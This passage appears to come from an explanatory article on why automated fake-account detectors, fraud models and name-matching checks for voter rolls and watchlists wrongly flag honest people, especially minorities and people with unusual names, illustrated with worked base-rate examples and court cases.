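The 3.3% result is far lower than the one in three calculated above for a site with 1% spam. LinkedIn may have flagged only the very lowest scores, and spam was probably more common among new sign-ups than among established accounts. Many mistakes may also have gone unnoticed.

In *Its All in a Name*, Beskow and Carley (2018) adapted the n-gram method to Twitter handles and measured errors in a similar way. They trained a classifier to recognise random strings of 15 characters, ran it on the accounts behind 433 million tweets, and flagged 1.7 million accounts. Their "false positive rate" of about 1% is the share of 1,000 flagged handles in which they could see a clear word or acronym, so a real person with a meaningless-looking handle would not count as an error. They also examined 100 of the flagged accounts and found that 87 behaved like bots and 13 were no longer available.

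The flagged accounts were mostly English, but the proportions of Japanese and Arabic ones were surprisingly high. Bots may have been more common in those languages. Another possible reason is that Twitter handles can contain only Latin letters, digits and underscores, so people who write their names in another script may care less about what their handle spells and be more likely to accept a random one. Beskow and Carley did not test this second explanation.

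Large platforms still publish error figures that depend on who gets a review. According to Meta (2025), Facebook terminated 106.3 million accounts in the EU for "account integrity" reasons between January and June 2025. It received 2.84 million appeals and restored 557,000 accounts. The restored accounts equal 0.5% of the terminations and 20% of the appeals, though some appeals concerned earlier terminations. Most of the terminated accounts were presumably fakes whose makers never appealed, but honest users who gave up would look the same in the data.

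Meta's indicator of accuracy is the share of automated actions that it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta cautions that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", and the same caveat applies to Freeman's 3.3%.

Since July 2025, the EU has required large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in a standard format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports. For the second half of 2025, LinkedIn claimed a precision of 98%, which would mean a false discovery rate of 2%, and Facebook claimed 96%. These figures cover all kinds of moderation, not just fake accounts. One reason to be careful with them is that LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative under its own rules, but the EU's public database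 contained only 150,000 for the same six months.

### From names to behaviour

Freeman expected spammers to change their names once LinkedIn started blocking them, and planned to retrain the detector regularly. A single fake account may have a real-sounding name, so two years later Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) built a classifier that judges a whole group of accounts that seem to come from the same person. It still uses names, but as statistics about the group. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), @Scale's summary of a LinkedIn talk on this approach, explains that one person may create thousands of fake accounts. An honest person with an odd name should be safer, as long as the software doesn't group them with fakes.

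Later systems rely more on what accounts do. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) describes a tool that looks for new fakes that have got past the classifiers at registration but have not yet made many connections. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) explains that the tool analyses friend requests and how people respond to them. LinkedIn's *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity* (2021) describes a model that works directly on the sequence of requests an account sends to the site. By then Freeman had moved to Facebook (USENIX, *David Freeman, Facebook*) and helped build the system of 20,000 features described by Xu and colleagues. They argue that attackers can easily make an account look legitimate by itself, but have much less control over what its friends do.

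Language models have made convincing names and profiles even easier to produce. Gulati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Weak Links in LinkedIn*, found that AI-written profiles got past existing detectors, and proposed training the detectors on such profiles. Platforms are also using language models to find fakes. In late 2025, Meta said that in one test the latest models had beaten its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities. By March 2026 it had begun to deploy more advanced AI systems, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Neither announcement gives error rates for people with unusual names.

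Names have recently become useful evidence again, for almost the opposite reason. Language models inventing a person tend to choose the same few plausible names, and *The Ghost Couple* (2026) used those names to search for AI-written material online. The search led to 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository, that claimed to come from journals that don't exist. The most frequent author was "Elena Vasquez", although the researchers hadn't used her name to collect the records.

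A filter built on this finding would flag real people called Elena Vasquez, even though the name is not unusual. It might also go out of date quickly. *The Ghost Couple* tested nine versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found evidence that the company had been suppressing the favourite names in newer releases. If fakes start to appear under other names, a growing share of the Elena Vasquezes the filter flags will be real people.

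## Why do the errors gather on minorities the system was never told about?

Neither Indeed's outlier detector nor LinkedIn's name detector had an input for ethnicity or gender. Leaving these out doesn't spread the errors evenly, because other inputs carry much of the same information. In *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, Kamalaruban and Drage (2024) found that removing gender from models that detect fraudulent payments did not reduce the bias, probably because correlated features remained. Their data were synthetic, so the effect on real payments could differ.

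### One feature, two meanings

A proxy is a feature that reveals group membership. A first name on a CV often reveals gender, and a combination of weaker clues can do the same. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, therefore measure proxy strength by training a second model to predict the group from all the other features together.

A proxy can cause errors even when two groups are equally honest. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more of them, so the errors predict a worse candidate, but non-native speakers have another reason to make them. A classifier that can't tell the two reasons apart will underrate good candidates who learned English late.

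One-word names work the same way. Suppose 2% of a site's accounts are fake, both among Indonesians and among everyone else, and 20% of the fake accounts in each group have a one-word name. Among honest users, 30% of Indonesians have one, compared with 0.5% of other people. Indonesians make up 1% of the site's users.

| Accounts with a one-word name | Share that are fake |
|---|---|
| Indonesian users | 1.3% |
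| Other users | 45% |
| Everyone together | 34% |

A classifier without the user's country as an input gives every account with a one-word name a 34% chance of being fake. If the site flags accounts that score 30% or higher, it flags the 30% of honest Indonesians who have one-word names, but only 0.5% of other honest users. Yet among Indonesians a one-word name is a slight sign of honesty, because fewer than the usual 2% of accounts with such names are fake. If the engineers added country as an input, the classifier would stop flagging these Indonesians. It would still flag honest users from elsewhere with one-word names, because their accounts would score 45%.

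Features can also be more informative about one group than another. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, describe fraudsters who give fake email addresses and open bank accounts while posing as older people, who tend to have larger credit lines. The email address then separates fraudulent from honest applications better among customers who report being older, so error rates can differ by age even if fraud is equally common at every age.

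### Few examples and noisy records

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its total error, and mistakes on 200 people in a million barely affect that total. Ceccon and colleagues found that this contributed less to unfair results than is usually claimed, though many researchers and regulators treat it as a main cause. They took seven standard datasets, five tables of personal or local statistics and two collections of medical images, and removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping it in the test data. This did less harm than combining strong proxies with wrong labels.

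One likely reason is that the groups resembled everyone else in the ways that mattered for the prediction, so patterns learned from the majority still worked. This may not hold for rare names, because a classifier that scores spelling can't learn what Icelandic names look like from English ones, however many it sees.

Noisy data are another cause. Suppose a detector scores how much each person's records disagree with one another, and its threshold flags 2% of honest people in the majority. If honest members of a minority have the same average score but a 50% larger standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 8.5% of them, assuming scores in both groups are normally distributed. Clerks who transliterate names differently or cut them short could easily create that extra spread.

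Small differences in the chance of a match also add up over many checks. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that raises an alert when a person matches enough suspicious attributes by chance. The system stays reliable until it checks about 1,400 attributes for people with a 0.5% chance of matching each one, but only 350 for people with a 2% chance. Both limits correspond to an average of seven chance matches, which the second group reaches four times sooner. A stricter threshold for both groups delays the failure but doesn't remove the difference.

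### Labels from earlier enforcement

Wrong labels do more lasting damage because the next classifier is trained on them as if they were correct. Suppose a site has 1,000 honest members with one-word names and 20 fake ones. That makes 2% of these accounts fake, the same as on the rest of the site. An old name rule catches all 20 fakes but also suspends 100 honest members. Twenty of them appeal successfully, and the other 80 stay in the records as fakes. The data now show 100 fakes among 1,020 accounts, or nearly 10%. A new classifier trained on these data will overestimate the risk of one-word names fivefold, even if its engineers have deleted the old rule.

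The new classifier may then suspend more people with one-word names and produce more wrong labels. The site will discover few of these, because an account it blocked at sign-up can't build a record of honest use. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that it also affects audits. If an operator compares groups using only the people it accepted, a classifier can look fair while wrongly rejecting many members of one group.

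Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn the truth mainly about the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that a model updated only on those claims can fail to learn the true pattern of fraud. An insurer therefore has to choose between investigating the most suspicious claims and investigating some others in order to learn. An operator that never checks whether its flags were right has also chosen not to learn, perhaps without noticing.

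### What shrinking a group does to four detectors

Outlier detectors don't use labels, so they can't learn from wrong ones, but they are more sensitive to the shape of the data. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a simulation in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024). It had two groups of 1,000 people with the same share of true offenders, either 5% or 10%. Each person had 15 features: five that differed between the groups but had nothing to do with offending, five that were linked to offending, and five that were irrelevant. In some runs the offenders all resembled one another, as accounts made by one script might, and in others each offender was odd in a different way.

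Ding and colleagues then damaged the data of one group and left the other alone. They tried four kinds of damage:

- deleting between 1% and 80% of the group at random
- deleting the same proportions of its offenders only
- making its features noisier, or shifting their average
- giving between 5% and 40% of its members some of the other group's features and relabelling them as members of that group.

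They ran four detectors on the results, and each flagged as many people as there were true offenders. Isolation Forest, the method Indeed uses, counts the random cuts needed to separate a person from everyone else, and a low count marks that person as an outlier.

Local outlier factor (LOF) compares a person's distance from their nearest neighbours in the data with those neighbours' distances from their own nearest neighbours. Somebody two units from neighbours who are themselves two units apart scores about 1, which is normal. If the neighbours are only half a unit apart, the score is about 4.

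The fourth detector was FairOD, an autoencoder that also tries to flag both groups at equal rates. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Records it rebuilds badly count as outliers.

Deleting most of one group had opposite effects on the first two detectors. The remaining members were more thinly spread, so Isolation Forest needed fewer cuts to separate them and flagged more of them, including more honest ones. LOF flagged fewer because it compared each remaining member with neighbours who were just as thinly spread, so the group's offenders no longer stood out. Because the total number of flags was fixed, LOF flagged more honest people in the full-sized group instead.

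Like Isolation Forest, the autoencoder did worse on the smaller group, though the gap was less severe. Training reduces the total rebuilding error, and a small group adds little to that total, so the network became better at rebuilding the large group.

| Damage to one group | Isolation Forest | LOF | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer members | Flags the group much more | Flags the group less | Flags the group more |
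| Fewer offenders | Flags more than the group's share of offenders | The same | The same |
| Noisier features | Flags more of its honest members | The same | The same |
| Members with mixed features | Flags slightly more of its honest members | Flags far more | Flags more |

The row on noisier features applies when each offender is unusual in a different way. Noise made little difference when the offenders resembled one another. Shifting the group's average also had almost no effect, so a group can differ clearly from the majority without being flagged more often.

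In the last row, the mixed features broke the group into many small clusters, which LOF flagged as outliers. When enough people had mixed features, it flagged nobody from the other group. Isolation Forest did better because it could still split on the features linked to offending. Ding and colleagues were thinking of people who hide their background for fear of discrimination. People whose records combine typically male and typically female features might produce a similar pattern, although the simulation did not cover gender presentation.

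FairOD handled the shrunken group well but was about as vulnerable as the others to mixed features. Equal flag rates can also hide unequal accuracy. *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (Song, Li and Liu, 2021) gives the example of a detector that flags 5% of each of two groups but catches 5% of the true outliers in one and 10% in the other.

Song and colleagues attribute the risk of discrimination to a "strong correlation between the minority and outliers". In the simulation, the risk seemed to depend on how well the detector's definition of an outlier fit the data. With a shrunken group, LOF and Isolation Forest over-flagged different groups. Some definitions are even riskier for small groups. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025) describes a variant of LOF that sorts records into large and small clusters and compares members of the small clusters with the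 large ones. This variant could easily flag a tight-knit minority that ordinary LOF passes over.

Ding and colleagues stress that errors can gather on minorities even when nobody has damaged the data, because real groups differ in size, spread and variety. One of their examples is the 2011 dispute over platforms that blocked uncommon names, which they connect to the wide variety of African first names. But they did not test real names. They used simple simulated data with one kind of damage at a time, and tuned the detectors using the correct answers. Real operators rarely have those answers, so their detectors may do worse.

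### Hats, beards and double chins

In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) looked for similar effects in 63,233 photographs of faces from two collections, one of celebrities and one that also included politicians, athletes and criminals. They used two detectors, an autoencoder and a one-class network. The one-class network is trained to map every photograph close to a single central point, and it treats photographs that land far away as outliers. The two collections had 111 tags in total, such as "beard" or "eyeglasses". Comparing people with and without each tag, for each detector, gave 222 comparisons.

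In more than 70% of the comparisons, the flag rates of the two groups differed by less than 20%. Fewer than 2% of the groups fared badly every time, including people tagged as chubby, as having a double chin, or as wearing hats. For most of the others, the result depended on the combination of detector and collection. The autoencoder flagged bearded celebrities about 3.2 times as often as other celebrities, but in the second collection the ratio was only 1.06. The one-class network, which treats a narrower range of inputs as normal, was less fair overall than the autoencoder.

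Livanos and Davidson then compared four possible causes. The best predictor of unequal flagging was how badly the autoencoder rebuilt a group's photographs. Variation in irrelevant parts of the picture, such as hats and backgrounds, was second, and errors in the tags were third. Group size was the weakest predictor, which is surprising because an earlier study that Davidson co-wrote had found that such detectors mostly picked out men and people of colour, and had attributed this to their rarity in the data.

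These are correlations, so they can't establish what caused the flags. The claim that the four proposed causes together explain nearly everything is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical model used whichever cause fitted each group best. A test on 10,000 sets of invented data suggests that the result is not just an artefact of that selection. Nobody had decided which photographs were truly abnormal, so the study measured who gets flagged but not how many of the flags were mistakes.

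The result on irrelevant variation is probably the most useful for engineers. If hats and backgrounds can make a face look abnormal, then accents, titles and a second script may do the same to a name.

### A faker can change names

The explanation so far assumes that people don't change their behavior in response to the classifier. In practice, someone who makes fake accounts can stop using a name that attracts flags, while an honest person usually can't.

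Suppose 5% of a million accounts are fake, and a filter flags every surname that isn't on its list. At first, 30% of the fakes and 10% of the honest people have unlisted surnames. The filter flags 15,000 fakes and 95,000 honest people, so 86% of its flags are wrong. The fakers then notice, and the share of fakes with unlisted surnames falls to 3%. The filter now catches only 1,500 fakes, a tenth as many as before, but still flags the same 95,000 honest people.

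Computer scientists call the study of this kind of reaction strategic classification. The basic model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier and tries to judge people by their original features. Contestant sees the classifier and may change the features Jury will look at, but does so only if acceptance is worth more than the effort or money the change takes. For example, if a school admits children according to how many books their parents own, parents may start buying books they never read.

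Hardt and colleagues designed a classifier that allows in advance for the changes people make to get past it. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when the spammers changed only a little. The model assumes that the designer knows how hard each change is to make and that the people being classified always make the best move. It also treats each change as equally hard for everybody, which fits names poorly. Someone using a fake unusual surname can replace it in seconds, but an honest person may need a court order and new documents.

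Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, drop that last assumption. In their model, one group can change its features more easily than the other, and both groups contain qualified and unqualified people. The classifier must apply the same rule to both groups.

Suppose people score from 0 to 1, and everyone whose original score is at least 0.5 deserves acceptance. People in the group that can raise their scores more easily find it worthwhile to do so by up to 0.3, while those in the other group find it worthwhile only up to 0.1.

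| Published threshold | Original scores wrongly accepted (low-cost group) | Original scores wrongly rejected (high-cost group) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A threshold below 0.6 or above 0.8 would only add errors. So any sensible threshold falsely accepts only people in the low-cost group and falsely rejects only people in the high-cost group. Hu and colleagues prove this for any two groups that fit their assumptions. These fairly strong assumptions include that everyone knows the rules and the costs, and that a higher score never hurts.

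Subsidies for the high-cost group don't always help either. The institution changes its classifier in response, which in some cases leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the institution.

Milli and colleagues study the same problem through a classifier's social burden, which is the average cost that people who deserve acceptance must bear to get accepted. In their model, an institution that becomes more accurate by guarding against manipulation always increases this burden. If changing features costs one group ten times as much as another, and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is nine times the smaller burden. A higher threshold either widens the gap or leaves it unchanged.

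The proofs assume that looking more honest always takes effort. This is roughly true of credit scores, which Milli and colleagues use as their real-world example. Among 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, and the gap in burden grew as the lender's threshold rose. The assumption is less true of fake names, because a faker can enter "Smith" as easily as an unusual name, and so can adapt more easily than the theory allows.

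Later models come closer to the situation of someone who can't change their name. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) represents possible changes as a network in which people can move only along existing links, so somebody with no link to an accepted position stays rejected. The model also treats accepting an honest person who had to change their features as a correct decision, with no loss. It would therefore count no error if a platform accepted Dana Lone Hill only after she called herself Dana Miller.

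Some kinds of features need not impose this burden. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a classifier that relies on features that cause the outcome can stay accurate however far people adapt, and may even leave them better off. A name doesn't cause abuse. But sending thousands of unwanted messages is itself abuse, so a spammer who adapts to a message limit has to send fewer of them.

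Platforms usually keep their rules secret, which slows people's adaptation to them. But Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions. Someone who registers a thousand accounts can compare the names that get through with those that don't, while an honest person typically has one name and one account to learn from.

### When rarity really does predict abuse

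Rarity is sometimes a good clue to abuse. Freeman's unseen letter combinations came mostly from spammers, and hardly any honest person applies for forty jobs in a minute. The clue works best when few honest people share the feature and the abusers either don't know that it gives them away or can't avoid it. Abusers who want to send thousands of applications quickly can't avoid the unusual speed, but they don't need an odd name to send spam.

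Even a good clue can flag mostly innocent people when fake accounts are rare. Locking out ten honest people to stop one fake could be worth it if a single fake did enormous damage, but for most spam it clearly isn't. An email check that takes an honest person a minute is much easier to justify.

Ding and colleagues make a stronger version of the reply, arguing that it could be appropriate to penalise groups at different rates when there is evidence that they offend at different rates. But that evidence often comes from earlier enforcement, which in the example above made one-word names look five times as risky as they were.

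Even if the difference is real, the honest members of the riskier group pay for it. Rearranging the formula for the false discovery rate, here called d, gives the false positive rate f in terms of the base rate b and the share of fakes caught t:

f = t × b / (1 − b) × d / (1 − d)

If 1% of accounts are fake in one group and 4% in another, a classifier that catches 80% of the fakes in each group, with half of its flags wrong in each, flags 0.8% of honest people in the first group and 3.3% in the second. An honest person in the second group is about four times as likely to be flagged, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

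Pombal and colleagues saw this pattern in more than 500,000 applications to open accounts at a European bank. They added artificial group labels so that fraud was four times as common in one group, and the algorithms they tried produced more false positives in that group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated population of 20,000. It appeared at every threshold applied to both groups, even though a given score meant the same risk in each.

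How much this matters depends on what happens after the flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may be the fairer goal for a test that only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates matter more for a decision to detain someone. A short check at sign-up is closer to a second look, and locking an account is closer to detention.

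A mild response, such as an identity check, also has to be one that flagged people can pass. If a site asks someone with a one-word name for a document that matches the first and last names they typed, the check may fail for the same reason the filter did.

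## Why do checks that compare a name with records go wrong?

Record matching means deciding whether two entries, such as a voter registration and a driving licence, belong to the same person. It can produce a false match, which treats two people as one because their details look alike, or a false mismatch, which treats one person as two because their name appears differently in each record.

A watchlist search flags people whose names match a record, so false matches hurt honest people. An identity check flags people whose names don't match their records, so the harm comes from false mismatches instead. Looser matching, such as ignoring hyphens or accepting similar spellings, reduces false mismatches but creates more false matches.

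| Naming practice | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common first name with a common surname | False match | Many people share the full name |
| Son named after his father | False match | The two may also share an address |
| Double surname or hyphen | False mismatch | One record may keep only half of the name |
| New surname at marriage | False mismatch | Some records still show the old one |
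| New first name after transition | False mismatch | Some records still show the old one |
| Conversion to Latin letters | Both | One name gets several spellings, and several names get the same one |
| Mononym | Both | Clerks fill the empty box differently, or give many people the same filler |

People with rare names are unlikely to be mistaken for someone else, but a check is more likely to miss their own records. Nobody is likely to confuse Dana Lone Hill with another Dana Lone Hill, but a clerk could easily file her under Hill. Somebody called Maria Garcia is less likely to be misfiled and more likely to be confused with another Maria Garcia.

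### How many people share a name and a date of birth?

Adding the date of birth seems to solve the problem of shared names, but it works less well than one might expect. Suppose 500 people have the same full name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. Any two of them have a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a date of birth. But 500 people form 124,750 pairs, so about 5.7 pairs will match by chance:

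expected pairs = n(n − 1) / 2D

Here n is the number of people with the name and D is the number of possible dates.

| People with the name | Pairs expected to share a date of birth | Chance that a given person has a double |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 5.7 | 2.3% |
| 5,000 | 570 | 20% |

A name that is ten times as common produces about a hundred times as many false matches. People in groups where many share a few common surnames, such as Hispanic Americans, are therefore more likely to be falsely matched.

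An even spread of birth dates also gives the fewest matches. Names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be close in age. If all 500 were born within 20 years, about 17 pairs would match. If all 500 birthdays were unknown and a clerk had entered 1 January for each, only the year would separate them and about 2,080 pairs would match.

### Double votes and Crosscheck

Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, used a refined version of this calculation to estimate how many Americans voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They had a commercial file of 126 million vote records, in which about three million pairs shared a first name, a surname and a date of birth. For every combination of first name, surname and birth year, they subtracted the matches they expected by chance from the matches they found:

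estimated double votes = (m − cP) / (1 − c)

Here m is the number of pairs with the same birthday, P is the number of possible pairs, and c is the chance that two different people with that name and birth year share a birthday. The estimate of c allowed for the day of the week and for names that are more common at certain times of year. For example, women called June were often born in June, and women called Josefina were often born on 19 March, the name day for Josefina.

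The data needed heavy cleaning first. In 14% of the records, the birthday fell on the first of the month, where about 3% would be normal, because some election officials use such dates when the real one is missing. Goel and colleagues dropped these records, along with seven states where many people at the same address seemed to share a name and a date of birth, probably because fathers' and sons' records had been mixed up.

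This left 104 million records and 763,133 matching pairs. By their estimate, only about 21,700 of the pairs were double votes, and the other 97% each matched two different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, that gives about 33,000 double votes, or one in 4,000 votes. An older method that accounted less for changing fashions in names would have given an estimate of about 200,000 from the same cleaned data.

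Even the lower figure is probably too high, because a clerk who marks the wrong line in a poll book can make it look as if someone voted twice. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina politician, seemed to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother had signed next to his old entry in South Carolina. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of unused registrations as used, that would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. An audit in Philadelphia found an error rate of 1%, which would cut the national estimate to about one in 13,000 if the city were typical.

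The Interstate Crosscheck program matched voter registrations across states without subtracting coincidental matches. Kansas ran it for other states, which sent in their registrations and got back a list of those with the same first name, surname and date of birth as a registration in another state. In 2017, 28 states exchanged 98 million records through it, according to the Associated Press (2019).

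Iowa gave Goel and colleagues its 2012 Crosscheck list, which had 100,140 pairs of voter registrations. In 34,900 pairs, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The digits differed in 8,913 of those pairs, so about a quarter of these matches were false. In the other 65,240 pairs, at least one state lacked the digits, so officials could not use them to check the match.

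| Registrations used to vote in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |

Of the 1,483 pairs that looked like double votes, seven probably were.

Indiana had told its officials to cancel a registration if a newer one in another state had the same name and date of birth. Applied to every pair in the "same digits" column, this policy would have cancelled 2,542 registrations that people used to vote once, to prevent seven double votes. That is 363 legitimate votes impeded for each double vote prevented, which Goel and colleagues report as more than 300. In the 2014 data, the ratio is 224. Because the 2012 ratio is based on only seven double votes, its true value could be anywhere between about 180 and 900 through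 chance alone. Even with ten times as many double votes, the policy would have impeded 36 legitimate votes for each one.

The 2,542 voters had registered in two states and were voting with the older registration, perhaps because they had moved back. They had not been confused with someone who shared their name. Indiana's rule did not require the digits to match, so it would also have affected people with shared names. With the second column included, the total is as many as 5,696 impeded votes, or about 810 for each double vote, though some of these voters would have noticed in time and registered again.

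In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Indiana's rule. Colorado left Crosscheck in January of that year, citing insufficient data and privacy concerns (Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Withdraws from Kansas Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck* (2019)). By then the program was already idle, and poor security did more to end it than its false matches did. Hegeman reported for the Associated Press that Kansas had stopped using Crosscheck in 2017, after a federal audit found security weaknesses, and that a court settlement in December 2019 suspended it until the state added safeguards. The settlement resolved a lawsuit over Florida officials' release of 945 voters' partial Social Security numbers.

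### Georgia's "exact match"

In Georgia the errors were of the opposite kind. A 2002 federal law requires states to compare new voter registrations with driving licence or Social Security records, but lets each state decide what to do when they differ. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia described the state's system in *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2021), an order in a lawsuit by voting-rights groups and churches. Every night, software compared five items on paper applications with the state's licence records: first name, surname, date of birth, licence number and Social Security number. If the applicant had no licence, it used the last four digits of the Social Security number to check federal records instead.

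According to the plaintiffs' expert, Kenneth Mayer, the comparison could fail because of a misplaced hyphen, an apostrophe, a one-letter difference in spelling, or a typing error by the official who copied the form. The US Department of Justice blocked Georgia's system in 2009, partly because one swapped digit in a licence number could produce a mismatch in every field. It dropped its opposition a year later, after Georgia promised to monitor the system daily and notify applicants promptly.

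Between July 2013 and July 2015, Georgia cancelled more than 34,000 registrations under a similar system, and about 76% of them came from minority applicants, according to the Campaign Legal Center, which worked on the plaintiffs' side in a separate lawsuit. After a settlement, the state passed a law in 2017 to hold mismatched applications as "pending" and reject them if the applicant hadn't fixed the problem within 26 months.

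PolitiFact, citing an Associated Press analysis, reported that about 53,000 applications were pending shortly before the November 2018 election, most of them from Black applicants. The number fell to nearly 47,000 after the state removed duplicates from its own list. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found hyphenated names, nicknames and typing errors in the pending applications, as well as an applicant called "Jesus Christ". According to PolitiFact, pending applicants could still vote if they showed photo ID, though the two sides in the lawsuit disagreed about whether they could then vote normally.

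Unusual names don't explain most of the racial gap. In a Reuters report quoted by Election Law Blog, activists and state officials both said that Black applicants more often used paper forms, which are more prone to error than online ones. They disagreed about whether the applicants or the clerks made the mistakes. Either way, the applicants' records contained more errors, and a strict comparison flagged the resulting mismatches.

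Nobody established how many of the mismatches were false. Mayer was certain that some were but couldn't tell which applicants were wrongly on the list. The top lawyer in the office that ran the system put the error rate of the Social Security check at "20 or 30 percent" and called it "pretty ridiculous".

In April 2019, Georgia amended *Ga. Code § 21-2-220.1* (2017) so that an applicant whose name or number doesn't match is registered anyway, but has to prove their identity by the time they first ask for a ballot. The comparison still produces false mismatches, but the consequences for applicants are now much less serious.

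The change did not cover people whose licence records list them as non-citizens. These records can be out of date, because people who become citizens after getting a licence don't have to tell the licence office. Applicants listed as non-citizens stay off the voter roll until they prove their citizenship. Under a state regulation, *Ga. Comp. R. & Regs. 590-8-1-.02*, officials must also check a federal immigration database. After a trial, the court ruled in *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2022) that neither the identity check nor the citizenship check violated the Constitution or the Voting Rights Act.

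When a voter's record doesn't match, North Carolina requires county officials to check for errors first, normally within ten days. Hayes (2025) set out the state's procedures in *Numbered Memo 2025-03*, and the state updated them in July 2026. The current version lists the likely errors: added or missing hyphens, apostrophes and spaces, misspellings, and names in the wrong box. If the record still doesn't match, a new voter has to show identification at or before their first vote.

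Voters who have already shown it get a different flag. Poll workers ask them to help fix the record, but these voters can decline and still cast a regular ballot. A woman whose licence shows her maiden name might get a letter every year, but she won't lose her vote over the mismatch.

### Watchlists

Operators of sanctions and no-fly lists can't demand an exact match, because a wanted person could get past the check by changing one letter. Spellings also vary between documents. For example, Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, so the same name can become Mohammed, Muhammad, Mohamed or Mohamad on different passports. The search has to treat these spellings as equivalent, so a listed name matches more people.

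Suppose each of five spellings of a full name has 100 bearers. If the software treats the spellings as different names, about 1.1 pairs of people will share both a name and a date of birth, using the earlier assumptions. If it treats them as one name with 500 bearers, there will be about 5.7 such pairs. Merging the spellings therefore fixes the false mismatches but makes false matches about five times as common.

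For a watchlist, the number of people who match one listed person matters more than the number of matching pairs. If 500 honest travellers share that person's name, a check on names alone flags all of them. Also requiring an exact date of birth cuts the expected number flagged to 0.02. But the list may have only an approximate age. If the check accepts anyone born within two years of the estimated year, about 42 of the 500 still match.

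The credit bureau TransUnion sold a check that compared only consumers' first names and surnames with the US Treasury's sanctions list and alerted lenders to possible matches. In 2011 a car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing such an alert. His lawsuit, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, covered 8,185 people with alerts in their files. In 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed damages claims over the alerts only for the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business. Comparing birth dates as well would have cleared most people like Ramirez at almost no cost.

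The Transportation Security Administration compares US airline passengers' full names, dates of birth and recorded sex with its watchlists. Travellers whom it repeatedly confuses with someone else can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for a redress number. Adding this number to future bookings distinguishes them from people with similar details. However, travellers have to work out why they keep being delayed, apply, and remember to enter the number each time, and it doesn't help other people with the same name.

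### Comparing a name with an email address

Some fraud systems compare an applicant's name with something the applicant chose, such as an email address. *Turning the Tables* (2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which contains artificial account applications generated from real ones. The copy on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, has a column called "name_email_similarity". Its values run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean that the email address looks more like the name.

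A simple measure shows how this could go wrong. It is the share of two-letter sequences that appear in both the name and the part of the email address before the @ sign. The bank's formula may differ, but most measures of spelling similarity would rank these invented cases in much the same order.

| Applicant | Name on the form | Email name | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own name | Anna Miller | annamiller | 1.00 |
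| Married and kept her old address | Anna Okafor | annamiller | 0.33 |
| Transitioned but hasn't changed his legal name | Anna Miller | leomiller | 0.59 |
| Chose an address about a hobby | Anna Miller | goalkeeper | 0.11 |
| Fraudster using Anna Miller's identity | Anna Miller | annamiller2 | 0.95 |

The fraudster does better than three of the four honest people, because anyone can open a matching email account in a minute. The feature still catches fraudsters who reuse one address for many stolen names. But it is probably weak evidence by itself. *Turning the Tables* lists rank correlations with fraud for 25 numerical features, and none exceeds 0.09 in the original data. The features are numbered, not named, so readers can't tell which one is email similarity.

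A weak feature can still push an honest applicant's score over the threshold. The dataset's standard test sets the threshold to flag 5% of legitimate applicants, a rate that *Turning the Tables* describes as typical of what banks ask for. About 1.1% of applications in the main dataset are fraudulent. If the classifier catches 56% of those, about the best result on the artificial data, roughly 89% of the people it flags are honest.

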